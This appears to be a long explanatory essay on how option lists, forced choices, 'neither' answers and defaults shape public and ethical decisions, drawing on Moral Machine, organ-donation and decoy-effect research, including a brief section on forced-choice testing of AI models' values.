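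Having unpopular advocates is a poor reason to leave an option off a list. In May 2023, more people in Britain supported a ban on new oil and gas licenses than opposed one, although few liked Just Stop Oil, the group demanding it. When Berglund and colleagues asked 250 people that July what the group was demanding, only 17 gave a reasonably accurate answer. Whoever drafts the list should therefore find out how many people want the policy itself, and describe it without mentioning the group or its protests.

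If hardly anyone wants demolition, listing it may mainly change how the other options look. To check, the drafter can show one group the list with demolition and another group the list without it, then ask both how drastic the building ban seems. If the ban seems milder beside demolition but almost nobody chooses it, there is a good case for leaving demolition off the list. The drafter should also ask whether the list omits an option at the other end, such as a proposal to relax the existing building rules. If that proposal has as many supporters as demolition, leaving it out while listing demolition would favor the ban.

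An extreme option with real supporters should stay on the list, but the council can stop it from splitting the vote by asking citizens to approve or reject each option separately. In the invented example, the ban would get 55 approvals if everyone who wants demolition also approved the ban.

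## Allowing "neither", "treat them equally" or no answer

Citizens who approve or reject each option separately can reject all of them. A forced choice, which allows no abstention, tie or "neither" answer, removes that possibility. People who think the options are equally good, can't decide or object to the question still have to pick one, and their answers then look like preferences.

Suppose an official asks 100 panel members whether the helicopter should start on the east bank of the river or the west bank. Twenty prefer the east, 10 prefer the west and 70 think it makes no difference. If all 70 have to answer, and 56 of them pick the east because it comes first on the form, the official can report that 76 percent want to start there. In general,

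reported share = a + t × n,

where a is the share who really prefer the first option, n is the share with no preference, and t is the proportion of that second group who pick the first option when forced. The same 76 percent could come from 76 people with a firm view or from 20.

### Five answers in one box

Adding a "neither" box helps only partly, because people tick it for different reasons. The table lists five of these reasons for the choice between rescue plans A and B.

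| Answer | What a panel member might mean | What the official can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | The plans are equally good | Adopt either plan |
| Undecided | I can't tell yet which is better | Offer time or information |
| Refusing the question | A panel shouldn't be deciding this | Answer the objection |
| Doing nothing | Send no helicopter | Treat it as a third plan and state who would die |
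| Drawing lots | Toss a coin between the plans | Treat it as a rule and check that people accept it |

An official who counts 30 ticks for "neither" might conclude that 30 people oppose a rescue, when most of them would have been happy with either plan.

A tie is easy to confuse with indecision. One way to tell them apart is to improve plan A slightly, so that it rescues 91 people instead of 90. Anyone who thought the plans were exactly equal should now choose A. Someone who still can't choose was undecided, or doubts that lives rescued and danger to the crew can be compared so precisely.

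Preferring a lottery also differs from judging the plans equal. A person may want a lottery because everyone in danger has an equal claim to a chance of rescue, and so may object if the official picks a plan without one.

### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

The best-known dispute about a missing "equal" answer concerns the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) reports that the survey collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries or regions. Visitors saw pictures of two accidents and chose which one the car should cause when it could not avoid both. The accidents differed in several ways at once, and the researchers estimated statistically how much each of nine features affected who was spared. People most strongly favored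 humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare women and people who were fit, had high status or were crossing legally.

Participants could not answer that the car should ignore a person's gender or status. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether adding that option changed people's answers, using samples from the United States and Britain. They asked 1,129 people which of two kinds of people cars should save, varying one feature at a time, and gave another 1,223 the extra option of treating both equally. When the feature was gender, 87.7 percent of the first group chose to save women, but 97.9 percent of the second group chose equal treatment.

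These two results are consistent. Someone who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men third will choose to save women when forced to pick between the two groups, and will choose equal treatment when it is offered. This doesn't violate regularity. Answers to the forced question show whom people want cars to favor if cars must favor somebody. A government writing rules for cars would first want to know whether people want cars to favor anybody.

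In their reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who had run the Moral Machine, objected to the wording. Two of the options were that the car should kill one group and save the other, but the third was only that it should "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse.

Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second experiment, with 843 Americans, the third option was that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. Awad and colleagues point out that, on half of the questions, the share choosing equality was 16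 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first experiment. Some of that drop may reflect the change from a roughly representative sample to an online panel.

A third experiment asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, while the other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Participants picked the first car in 89.9 percent of their choices. But this was also a forced choice, and neither car suited people who wanted cars to spare children but ignore gender and status.

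Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from people who could express indifference. After making 13 decisions, 585,531 Moral Machine users chose to set a slider for each feature, with one group at each end and a midpoint meaning that the feature should not matter. They still clearly favored humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common answer was the midpoint, consistent with the weak preferences found in the main survey. The only clear discrepancy was status, where users had favored high-status people in their decisions but set the slider to equality.

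The sliders avoid the problem with the word "kill", but each one started at a position estimated from the user's own forced choices, which may have pulled the final answer towards those choices. The results were similar among people who moved a given slider, but this doesn't rule out such a pull, because someone can move a slider and still stop short of the midpoint.

The two sides largely agree that people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. They disagree about whether people want cars to consider age, and the answer depends heavily on what "equally" means.

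### Equal treatment still needs a rule

A car that ignores the victims' ages still needs a rule for where to go, so Paulo and colleagues replaced "treat equally" with three specific rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. They asked 102 people about all three. Across the dilemmas, 76 percent chose the impartial option when it meant staying on course, 67 percent when it meant choosing at random, and 61 percent when it meant alternating.

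| Wording of the impartial option | Gender | Status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives equally (Bigman and Gray, first experiment) | 98% | – | 77% |
| Decide without considering personal features (second experiment) | 93% | 85% | 61% |
| Follow one of three specific rules (Paulo and colleagues) | 90% | 74% | 41% |

Support for ignoring age falls from about three-quarters to two-fifths as the wording becomes more specific. The samples differed, and the last one was small, so wording may not explain the whole decline. But a drafter who writes only "treat them equally" may get approval for the principle from people who would reject every way of applying it.

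The rules can also have very different consequences. In one of Paulo and colleagues' examples, a car will hit a mother and her child unless it swerves left, killing only the child, or right, killing only the mother. Three possible rules all ignore age, but few people would be indifferent between them. Staying on course is impartial but kills both. Choosing at random among all three directions kills 4/3 people on average, and choosing at random between left and right always kills one.

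### Equal values, lopsided choices

Awad and colleagues also defended the forced-choice design by arguing that people who thought age should not matter could ignore it when they answered. If millions did so, they argued, their choices would cancel out and the survey would show no preference about age. The argument assumes that people with no preference choose evenly between the options.

Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, found that they don't. Participants imagined that their job was to evaluate medical projects. In a matching task, they first filled in a missing number to make two projects equally attractive, such as how many men one project must treat to be as good as another that treats 100 women. Later they had to choose between the two projects, with their own number filled in. The researchers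 encouraged people who found the projects equally attractive to choose at random, and gave those in the second study a random number generator.

The first study analyzed answers to a matching task from 940 people recruited on Swedish campuses, 150 of whom made the choices at least a month later. In the second, 435 American online workers did both tasks in one session. The table shows how many people matched the two groups of patients as equal, and how many of those people then chose the group named first.

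| Patients | Matched as equal: Sweden, US | Then chose the first group: Sweden, US |
|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 88%, 95% | 84%, 82% |
| Own country or another | 76%, 81% | 94%, 90% |
| Children or adults | 31%, 57% | 82%, 88% |
| Existing or future patients | 19%, 15% | 100%, 98% |

Of the 354 people who chose the project for women in the American study, 337 had matched women and men as equal. Anyone who saw only the choices would have reported that 82 percent favored women.

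A very small preference could produce this pattern, because a forced choice shows which option people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. Someone who thinks that treating 100 women is as good as treating 100.4 men will write 100 in the matching task and still choose the women every time.

That can't be the whole explanation, because people's choices also departed from their matches when the numbers were unequal. Someone who writes that treating 150 adults is as good as treating 100 children should be indifferent between those two projects. But among Americans who had valued children more highly, 83 percent chose to treat the smaller number of children over the larger number of adults. Erlandsson and colleagues attribute this to the prominence effect, a tendency to give the more important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching. Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the study, had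 found the effect in 1975 by asking people to compare baseball players. People filled in a number of home runs that made two players equally valuable, then mostly chose the one with the better batting average.

The matching answers may also have been too cautious. People saw the number 100 beside the blank and may have adjusted too little from it. If someone thinks 200 adults are equivalent to 100 children but writes 150, choosing the children is consistent with their values. Some people may have misunderstood the task. In the American study, before exclusions, 26 percent gave equal numbers even when one project cost more than the other.

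For gender and nationality, Erlandsson and colleagues tentatively suggest that people look for the answer that is easiest to defend. On this account, they choose equality when it is available and otherwise choose whichever group they can more easily justify helping. If this is right, answers don't simply reveal a fixed preference, with or without an equality option, and a drafter should report whether the figures came from a question that included one.

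The order of the options can also affect which one people choose when the options are identical. When the Swedish participants chose between two identical projects, 61 percent took the one listed first. The American study varied the order, and people chose the two projects about equally often. Reversing the list on half the forms is an easy precaution, but it removes only the imbalance caused by order, and the preference for women appeared in both studies.

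### Who takes the exit

*The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) describes a 2003 finding by Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson that letting people put off a choice hurts an option that is average on everything more than one that is excellent on one attribute and poor on another. So requiring a choice should help the average option.

Suppose 100 citizens can choose a cheap flood plan, a moderate one, an expensive one or "no plan yet". The cheap and expensive plans get 25 votes each, the moderate plan gets 20, and "no plan yet" gets 30. The council then removes "no plan yet". If 20 of those 30 people move to the moderate plan and the other 10 split evenly between the cheap and expensive plans, the moderate plan wins with 40 votes to 30 for each of the others. It goes from last place to first even though nobody has changed their ranking. The 20 people who moved to it find it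 the least objectionable plan, but the council shouldn't mistake their votes for enthusiasm.

Letting people avoid the choice may therefore weaken the compromise effect, but decoys still worked in charity experiments that let people decline to give.

It is less clear why people decline to choose. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, argued that people put off decisions more when they have reasons to favor different options. They reported that adding or improving options could make people more likely to defer, look for other options or take the default. Such an increase violates regularity, as it did among the Ontario physicians. But *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* reports 40 replications with 26,703 participants, which cast doubt on the link between conflict and deferral. A large number of "undecided" answers is therefore poor evidence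 that the options are closely matched.

Bhatia and Mullett suggest that people build up support for each option as they think, and defer if no option has enough support when their time runs out. They also review evidence that people defer more when options share their good features and differ in their bad ones. Many ethical choices are like this. For example, two levee routes might protect the same village but flood different farms, so people can't use the benefit to choose between them and focus on who gets hurt. People also defer more when each option comes with a different kind of information. A drafter can avoid this by describing every plan on the same attributes.

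### Forced answers from AI models

Researchers have often measured the values of AI language models by giving them questionnaires written for people and requiring one of the listed answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues examined this practice using a popular political test that has no neutral answer. Models gave different answers when the researchers did not force a choice. Forced answers also varied with the instruction used to force them and with small changes in the statements' wording. The models tested are now long out of date, so the study is better evidence about the method than about any current system.

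Forcing a choice can exaggerate a slight tendency even more in a language model than in a person. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer. If it is set to always give the most probable one, a 51% to 49% split can produce the same answer 100 times out of 100.

Anyone checking an AI adviser can ask it about the same dilemma in three forms: with two options, with "equally good" added, and as an open question. Repeating each form with the options reversed would show whether their order matters. If the adviser picks plan A in the first form but rates the plans equal in the second, its first answer shouldn't count as support for A. Refusals should be counted separately, because they may come from the developer's policy on sensitive topics and reveal nothing about how the adviser would compare the plans.

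### The case against an exit

People may opt out to avoid decisions they ought to make. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones. This held even when waiting gave them no more flexibility, and even when it cost them money and brought no material benefit, but not when one option was clearly dominant. Grave ethical decisions are important and seldom have a dominant option, so many people may opt out of them without a good reason to wait.

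Some decisions also can't wait. If a valley is flooding and there is only one helicopter, a panel that answers "neither" leaves people on their roofs, so the form should describe "neither" as sending no help. A tie or an objection to the question is still worth recording, but the pilot can't use either to decide where to fly.

The drafter can get both kinds of information by asking twice. The first question offers plans A and B, and separate boxes for "equally good", "undecided", "send no help", "draw lots" and "I object to this question". The drafter then asks only the people who chose neither plan which they would pick if the panel had to adopt one. They should be free to refuse again. The official should publish the two sets of answers separately. If 35 of 100 members choose A, 30 choose B and 25 call the plans equally good, then 60 people are content with A and 55 with B, whichever plan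 the 25 pick in the second question.

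## Setting what happens if nobody chooses

Some people will leave a form blank or never return it, even if it has a box for every kind of doubt. Whoever drafts the form therefore has to set a default, which is the option that takes effect if nobody makes an active choice. Setting a default can change the result as much as adding an option can, even though the list stays the same.

Suppose the council in the flooded valley wants a register of private boats that rescuers may borrow. Of 100 boat owners, 40 will answer a letter about it: 30 will agree to lend their boats and 10 will refuse. If owners have to sign up (opt-in), the register will have 30 boats. If every boat is listed unless its owner objects (opt-out), the register will have 90. The 60 owners who never answer account for the whole difference, and the council doesn't know what they want.

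### Why people stay with the default

The simplest reason is effort, since an owner who wants to change the default has to find the letter, make a decision and post a reply. But effort can't explain everything. In 2003, the behavioral scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state, and to say whether they would be organ donors. Switching from the default took one click, yet only 42 percent agreed to donate when the default was not to be a donor, compared with 82 percent when the default was to be one and 79 percent when there was no default.

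A default can also become the reference point from which people measure gains and losses. An owner whose boat is already on the register would lose the chance to help neighbors by leaving, while one whose boat is off it would lose some control over the boat by joining. Someone who gives more weight to losses than to gains may therefore keep the default in either case. This is most likely when people have no settled view. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), for example, argue in *Defaults and Donation Decisions* that people construct their answer about organ donation when asked.

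People may also read the default as advice. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, tested this in four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. When participants played the role of policymakers, those who were willing to be donors and thought others ought to be were more likely to make donation the default. Participants also inferred that a policymaker who had made donation the default was more likely to be a donor and to believe that people ought to donate.

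A later replication with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, added a version with no default. People still drew conclusions about the policymakers' attitudes. They also saw a default of not enrolling as closer to having no default than a default of enrolling was. An official who leaves people off the register may therefore seem neutral despite having made a choice for them.

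Following an implied recommendation is reasonable if whoever set the default knows more than the chooser and wants the same things, just as the diner was right to learn from the menu. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found in laboratory experiments that people's willingness to accept a default depended on how well their interests matched those of the person who set it and on how good their own information was. But people followed defaults more often than they followed equally informative advice, so information can't be the only reason defaults work.

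Time pressure may matter too. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) pooled results from four experiments and four pilot studies. Making the desired action the default helped when people had to decide quickly, but helped little or not at all when they had longer.

### Organ donation: from the register to the operating room

Johnson and Goldstein are best known for comparing 11 European countries. On average, 98 percent of people in the seven opt-out countries counted as consenting to organ donation after death, compared with about 15 percent in the four opt-in countries. Those figures describe legal status, so in an opt-out country they include everyone who has never thought about the question. In *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, Collins describes how well-known writers misread the figures as the share of people willing to donate.

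Four quantities are easy to confuse: how many people the law counts as consenting, how many families agree when a relative dies, how many people become donors, and how many organs surgeons transplant. Johnson and Goldstein found a much smaller gap between opt-out and opt-in countries in donors than in consent. After allowing for other differences between countries, they estimated 16.4 donors per million people in opt-out countries and 14.1 in opt-in countries.

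England and the Netherlands switched to opt-out organ donation in 2020. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) compares the years before and after.

| Measure | England before | England after | Netherlands before | Netherlands after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families who agreed when asked (2019 and 2025) | 68% | 57% | 42% | 56% |
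| Potential donors with consent in the end (2017–2019 and 2022–2025) | 37.0% | 35.6% | 33.8% | 35.8% |

Dutch families asked about donation now agree more often, mostly because doctors are asking different families. The Dutch government wrote to all adults and recorded "no objection" for anyone who didn't reply. Many people responded by registering a refusal. Among potential donors in intensive care whose registration doctors checked, the share registered as "no" rose from 16 percent in 2017 to 39 percent in 2025. Doctors no longer approach many of these patients' families, so the families they do approach are more likely to agree. Across all potential donors, the increase of two percentage points could be due to chance.

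In both countries, fewer than half of families agreed to donation when the law had presumed the dead person's consent. McLaughlin and Mays (2024), in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*..., explain that English law no longer treats families as the decision-makers and expects them to support the donation. In practice, families can still stop it. They have some reason to hesitate, because the opt-out rule increases the number of people recorded as consenting partly by counting silence as consent, and silence is weak evidence of what someone wanted.

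England had 1,432 deceased donors in 2019 and 1,207 in 2025. The change in the law coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, and public opinion of the health service has since fallen sharply, so the law may not have caused the decline. The Netherlands reached a record of 360 donors in 2024, but Jansen and colleagues attribute part of the increase to donation after euthanasia and to better methods of preserving organs.

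Studies of several countries can separate the law's effect from the effects of such events a little better. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) compared donation rates in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales with each country's earlier trend. Donation had been rising by about 2.7 percent a year, and the switch to opt-out made no visible difference. The best estimate was a 1.7 percent fall, with plausible values from a 6.6 percent fall to a 3.5 percent rise.

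*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) instead compared six places that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 countries that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, or 7 percent, but this could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a fall of about 4 percent to a rise of about 18 percent, so a useful gain is still possible.

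They also found that living donors, who usually give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29 percent. Their surveys and experiments suggest that this may be because people who live under an opt-out rule are more likely to think there are already enough organs. If the estimated fall in living donors is right, the switch could reduce the number of transplants even though it increases the number of deceased donors. A deceased donor provides 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys on average, so 1.21 extra deceased donors per million would provide about two kidneys, while the missing living donors would have given between four and five. The estimate for living donors is imprecise, and three of the six switches took place during the pandemic.

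Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) are more optimistic. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, they treat presumed consent as one factor among many, alongside investment in hospitals. Spain shows how much the other factors matter. It adopted opt-out in 1979, but according to Dallacker and colleagues, donation began to rise only ten years later, after Spain had built a network of transplant coordinators. Spain now has one of the highest donation rates in the world, under a law much like England's.

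### Default amounts for donations

A default can also change what many individuals do while leaving the total almost the same. Altmann, Falk and colleagues (2014), in *Defaults and Donations*, ran an experiment on betterplace.org, Germany's largest website for charitable giving. Over 11 months and 683,910 visits, they randomly set the amount already in the donation box to €10, €20, €50 or zero. Visitors who saw zero had to enter an amount before they could give.

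Each default amount led more donors to give exactly that amount. The table compares each default with the zero setting. The middle columns show how much each default reduced the share of donors who gave less or more than the default amount.

| Default | Extra donors giving exactly this amount | Fewer giving less | Fewer giving more | Visits that led to a gift | Average gift per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
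| Zero | – | – | – | 3.35% | €1.69 |
| €10 | 6.4 points | 2.1 points | 4.3 points | 3.39% | €1.70 |
| €20 | 10.2 points | 6.0 points | 4.2 points | 3.35% | €1.68 |
| €50 | 6.5 points | 5.4 points | 1.1 points | 3.23% | €1.77 |

The €20 default led some people to give €20 instead of €5 or €10, but it led others to give €20 instead of €25 or €50, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out. The €50 default could lower few gifts, since few people had planned to give more than that, but slightly fewer visitors gave anything, which offset much of the expected rise in the average. The differences in the average gift are all small enough to be due to chance.

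The website also asked donors to add a percentage for its own running costs, and here higher defaults did raise more money. The additions were 2.9 percent of donations when the default was 5 percent, 3.9 percent when it was 10 and 4.8 percent when it was 15. Hardly anyone wanted to add more than the default, so few people lowered their additions because of it. Donors may also have given less attention to this second question. A drafter should therefore check the defaults on minor questions as carefully as the one on the main question.

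### How large are default effects?

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out, with 73,675 participants. Opt-out increased the choice of the default option by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in studies with a yes-or-no choice. Results varied widely, with a clear increase in 46 comparisons, no clear effect in ten and a decrease in two. Defaults had larger effects in consumer choices than in environmental ones, and when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

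Averages like this can be too high if journals mostly publish successful experiments. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they warn that their test is unreliable when results vary this much.

The dispute intensified in 2022, when Mertens and colleagues pooled studies of all kinds of nudges, including defaults, reminders and changes in how information looks. Their average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026). Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and concluded that no evidence of an effect remained. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives their corrected average as 0.04 and criticizes them for treating the average as the main result. Data Colada, a blog on research methods,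 argues that both averages are meaningless because they combine results that aren't comparable.

Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes an analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses in which the average effect of nudges was again indistinguishable from zero after correction. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) estimates that p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant, offset about half of the publication bias in the Mertens data.

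None of these averages is a corrected figure for defaults alone. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) separately estimated the effect of defaults at 0.58 standard deviations, close to the earlier 0.68, but it used only 14 results and the plausible range was 0.17 to 1.00. The doubts about nudges in general are a reason to expect a new default to have a somewhat smaller effect than the published average. The variation in effects matters more to someone drafting a form, because even a correct average is a poor guide to what will happen on one particular form.

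### A default, a required choice or a vote

The best argument for setting a default is that something has to happen to people who don't answer, so the council should pick the rule that does least harm. For the boat register, let q be the share of silent owners who would be willing to lend. Let w be the harm of borrowing a boat from an unwilling owner, and m the harm of leaving a willing owner's boat unused. Opt-out does less harm if

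q × m > (1 − q) × w, which is the same as q > w / (w + m).

If borrowing from an unwilling owner is three times as bad, the council should choose opt-out only when more than three-quarters of the silent owners would be willing. It can estimate that share by visiting a random sample of them. Some people will reject this calculation because they think it is wrong to use someone's property or body without real consent, no matter how many of the people who stayed silent would be willing.

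Policymakers may prefer to make everyone choose. A required choice implies less of a recommendation than a default does, and it gives families a clearer record of the person's wishes. Dallacker and colleagues suggest considering it for organ donation. It may not reduce registrations much, since people in Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment agreed to donate about as often without a default as under opt-out. But that question was hypothetical, and many people haven't decided. When Virginia asked residents to choose, about 24 percent of the first million said they were undecided. Forcing them to pick would create the same false preferences as removing the "neither" box. And unless the state penalizes people who don't answer, a required choice still needs a fallback for them, as the Dutch "no objection" category shows.

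The people affected could also choose the default. Swiss voters did this in a 2022 referendum, when they adopted opt-out for organ donation. A vote keeps officials from steering the result through a rule that few people notice, and a public campaign makes it more likely that people who do nothing know what they will be taken to have chosen. But a majority can still set a default that suits it and require the minority to do the paperwork to opt out. People who ignore official letters, and so end up with the default, may also not vote on what it should be.

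An active choice seems best when the decision is personal and people have time to think about it. For example, the council could ask boat owners to choose as part of renewing their mooring permits. For those who don't answer, a default the owners voted on would be easier to defend than one the council picked alone. Whichever rule the council adopts, it should tell people what the default is, who chose it and how to change it.

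### Continuing as now

Most lists of policy options have an unwritten default, which is to continue as now. If a town council can't agree on a levee, for example, no levee gets built. The drafter should list this outcome and describe it in the same terms as the other plans, including how many homes are likely to flood and what the repairs would cost. Otherwise, people may compare the known costs of a levee with an alternative that seems to cost nothing.

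Voting rules can strengthen this default. If a new plan needs two-thirds of the votes, 60 out of 100 citizens can want a levee and still not get one. The council can also change which outcome is the default. Suppose it has banned building near the river for five years, and its ten members now split five to five on whether to keep the ban. The tie ends the ban if renewing it takes a majority, but keeps it in place if repealing it takes a majority.

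## Whether the effects survive realism, expertise and group discussion

In most of the experiments described so far, people without special training made a hypothetical choice from a short list, on their own. A real flood panel has lives and money at stake and may include an ethicist, and its members will probably talk before they vote. Any of these differences could weaken a menu effect. Researchers have tested this mainly for the attraction effect.

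### Numbers and pictures

In 2014, two teams questioned whether decoys matter outside the laboratory. Frederick, Lee and Baskin pointed out in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that most successful experiments had described every option with numbers, such as a picture quality of 7.3, whereas shoppers usually look at the picture.

In one of their experiments, 507 people chose between a safer gamble, with a 73 percent chance of winning $197, and a riskier one, with a 28 percent chance of winning $516. Some people also saw a decoy for the riskier gamble, with a 23 percent chance of winning $507. The chances appeared either as numbers or as the shaded part of a wheel. A second experiment, with 791 people, used smaller prizes. In a third, 240 students chose between televisions whose picture quality appeared either as a score or as a photo. The table shows how often people chose the target without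 and with the decoy.

| Experiment | Numbers only | Wheel or photo |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles with large prizes | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles with small prizes | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

The drop from 53 to 35 percent could be due to chance, and it did not recur when Frederick and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 4,000 web users. Across all their experiments, decoys reliably helped the target in four of the five that used only numbers, two of the five that added a picture or a description to the numbers, and none of the 27 where people learned about at least one attribute in another way, such as by tasting a drink.

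One of those 27 repeated a well-known experiment on magazine subscriptions. In the original, 59 business students could buy online access or a more expensive package of online access and the printed magazine. Adding a print-only option at the same price as the package raised the package's share from 43 to 72 percent. Frederick and colleagues offered the same choice to 256 picnickers, who received an ice cream bar for taking part. The package's share was 26 percent without the print-only option and 23 percent with it.

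In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, the other team, Yang and Lynn (2014), made 91 attempts to produce the effect and got only 11 reliable results, fewer than expected given the size of their studies. *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) breaks these attempts down by type. Its percentages imply that about 9 of the 37 attempts with numbers alone succeeded, compared with 2 of the 54 that used images or verbal descriptions. So using numbers alone seems to make the effect more likely, but doesn't guarantee it.

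Huber, Payne and Puto, who discovered the effect, replied that it occurs only when people can see that the target dominates the decoy and do not already strongly prefer either the target or the competitor. Some of the failed experiments probably did not meet the second condition. In one, people chose between an apple and an orange, with a moldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy. Someone who strongly prefers oranges has no reason to switch to the good apple because a moldy one is also offered.

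The first condition explains the results for the gambles less convincingly. In the version with small prizes, the decoy offered the same chance of winning as the target, but a prize of $30 instead of $33. When the chances were shown on wheels, people could read both prizes and only had to see that the two shaded areas were the same size, but the decoy still had no effect.

The table also shows that changing the display can shift choices without any decoy. The risky gamble's share was 14 percent with numbers and 24 percent with a wheel, a difference almost as large as the decoy's effect. A drafter who replaces numbers with pictures to weaken a decoy may therefore shift choices in another way.

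### Films, subscriptions and longer lists

Later studies have supported both sides. In 2021, Trendl, Stewart and Mullett found no attraction effect when people chose among films by title. People often have strong tastes in films, and a title doesn't show that one film is better than another on every attribute, so this result is consistent with the effect's boundary conditions. It also suggests that many everyday choices don't meet those conditions.

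Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, ran a much larger test. They gave 2,293 Americans choices among six kinds of product, including apartments and highlighters. They varied whether people saw numbers or bar charts, how the table was laid out, and the order of the options, which made 24 displays in all. Their measure was

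target share = target choices / (target choices + competitor choices).

Each of the two main options was the target about half the time, so this share should be 50 percent if decoys have no effect. It was typically about 60 percent, and was reliably above 50 percent in 23 of the 24 displays. In the remaining display it was 54 percent, which narrowly missed the strict threshold that Hasan and colleagues had set because they ran so many tests.

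That is large enough to suggest a failure of regularity. As with the rescue plans, A's share beside its own decoy and B's share beside its own decoy should add up to no more than 100 percent. If d is the share of people who choose a decoy, a target share of 60 percent makes the sum

2 × 0.60 × (1 − d).

Based on earlier studies, Hasan and colleagues expected d to be between 5 and 10 percent, which would put the sum between 108 and 114 percent.

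The effect was less consistent for products whose details Hasan and colleagues had made up. It was reliable in 11 of 24 displays of these products, compared with 20 of 24 for two products taken from an earlier experiment. Selection may explain part of the gap, because Hasan and colleagues chose the older products for the strong effects they had already produced. Dividing the products into groups also left fewer choices to analyze, so the researchers could easily have missed smaller effects.

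Bar charts weakened the effect a little but did not remove it. This is consistent with the findings about drinks and photos, since a bar chart still shows each attribute as an amount that people can compare. The layout of the table made no overall difference, but the order of the options mattered. The effect was strongest when the decoy came first, the target second and the competitor last, and weakest when the competitor came between the other two.

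Kato and colleagues ran their field experiment on a Japanese website where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. The researchers randomly chose 7,584 artists with two subscription plans and emailed them a suggestion to add a third, which would cost more than the more expensive plan but offer nothing extra. Another 994 artists received no email. Only 4.4 percent of the artists who were emailed added such a plan, compared with 0.9 percent of those who were not.

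To estimate how the extra plan affected sales, Kato and colleagues in effect divided the difference in sales between the two groups by the 3.5-percentage-point difference in take-up. This multiplies the sales difference, and any error in it, by almost 29. For all artists together, the estimated gain in sales fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence of a gain was stronger for artists with middling sales, for whom the article reports an increase of 5.7 percent. But the underlying estimate is an increase of 5.75 in the natural logarithm of sales. That would mean sales rose more than 300-fold, so neither figure is a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

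It is also odd that sales rose because artists gained supporters, since a decoy that moves people from the cheap plan to the more expensive one should raise the average payment. And the third plan may not have been a true decoy, because a fan who wants to give an artist more money could sensibly pay a higher price for the same rewards.

*Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviews 460 tests of menu effects and related phenomena, and finds that the attraction and compromise effects have the strongest evidence of working in real purchases. But it also finds that experiments remain unrealistic overall, most seriously because participants' choices seldom cost them anything.

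Real lists often have more than three options. *Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces* found that decoys still work on longer lists. They were weaker when the list included compromise options, and they no longer helped the option in the middle. Decoys may therefore have less effect in a policy paper with a wide range of plans, though the middle plans may still gain from their position.

### Policy papers full of figures

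Doubts about whether decoys work in shops are only mildly reassuring for someone drafting a policy paper. Policy papers describe plans by costs, probabilities and numbers of people, much as the experiments that found a decoy effect described gambles and televisions. Readers usually can't see the outcomes for themselves, and many have no settled view on, say, how much danger to a helicopter crew is acceptable in return for 30 more rescues. The visitors to Ranworth Broad, who moved toward the plan with more birds when a decoy was on the list, were comparing similar figures.

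Other features of policy decisions should weaken the effect. Many people already hold strong views on taxes or abortion, and a decoy is unlikely to change those views. Describing the options in words may also weaken the effect, although Hao and Lewis found that decoys sometimes worked in dilemmas about motives and pollution.

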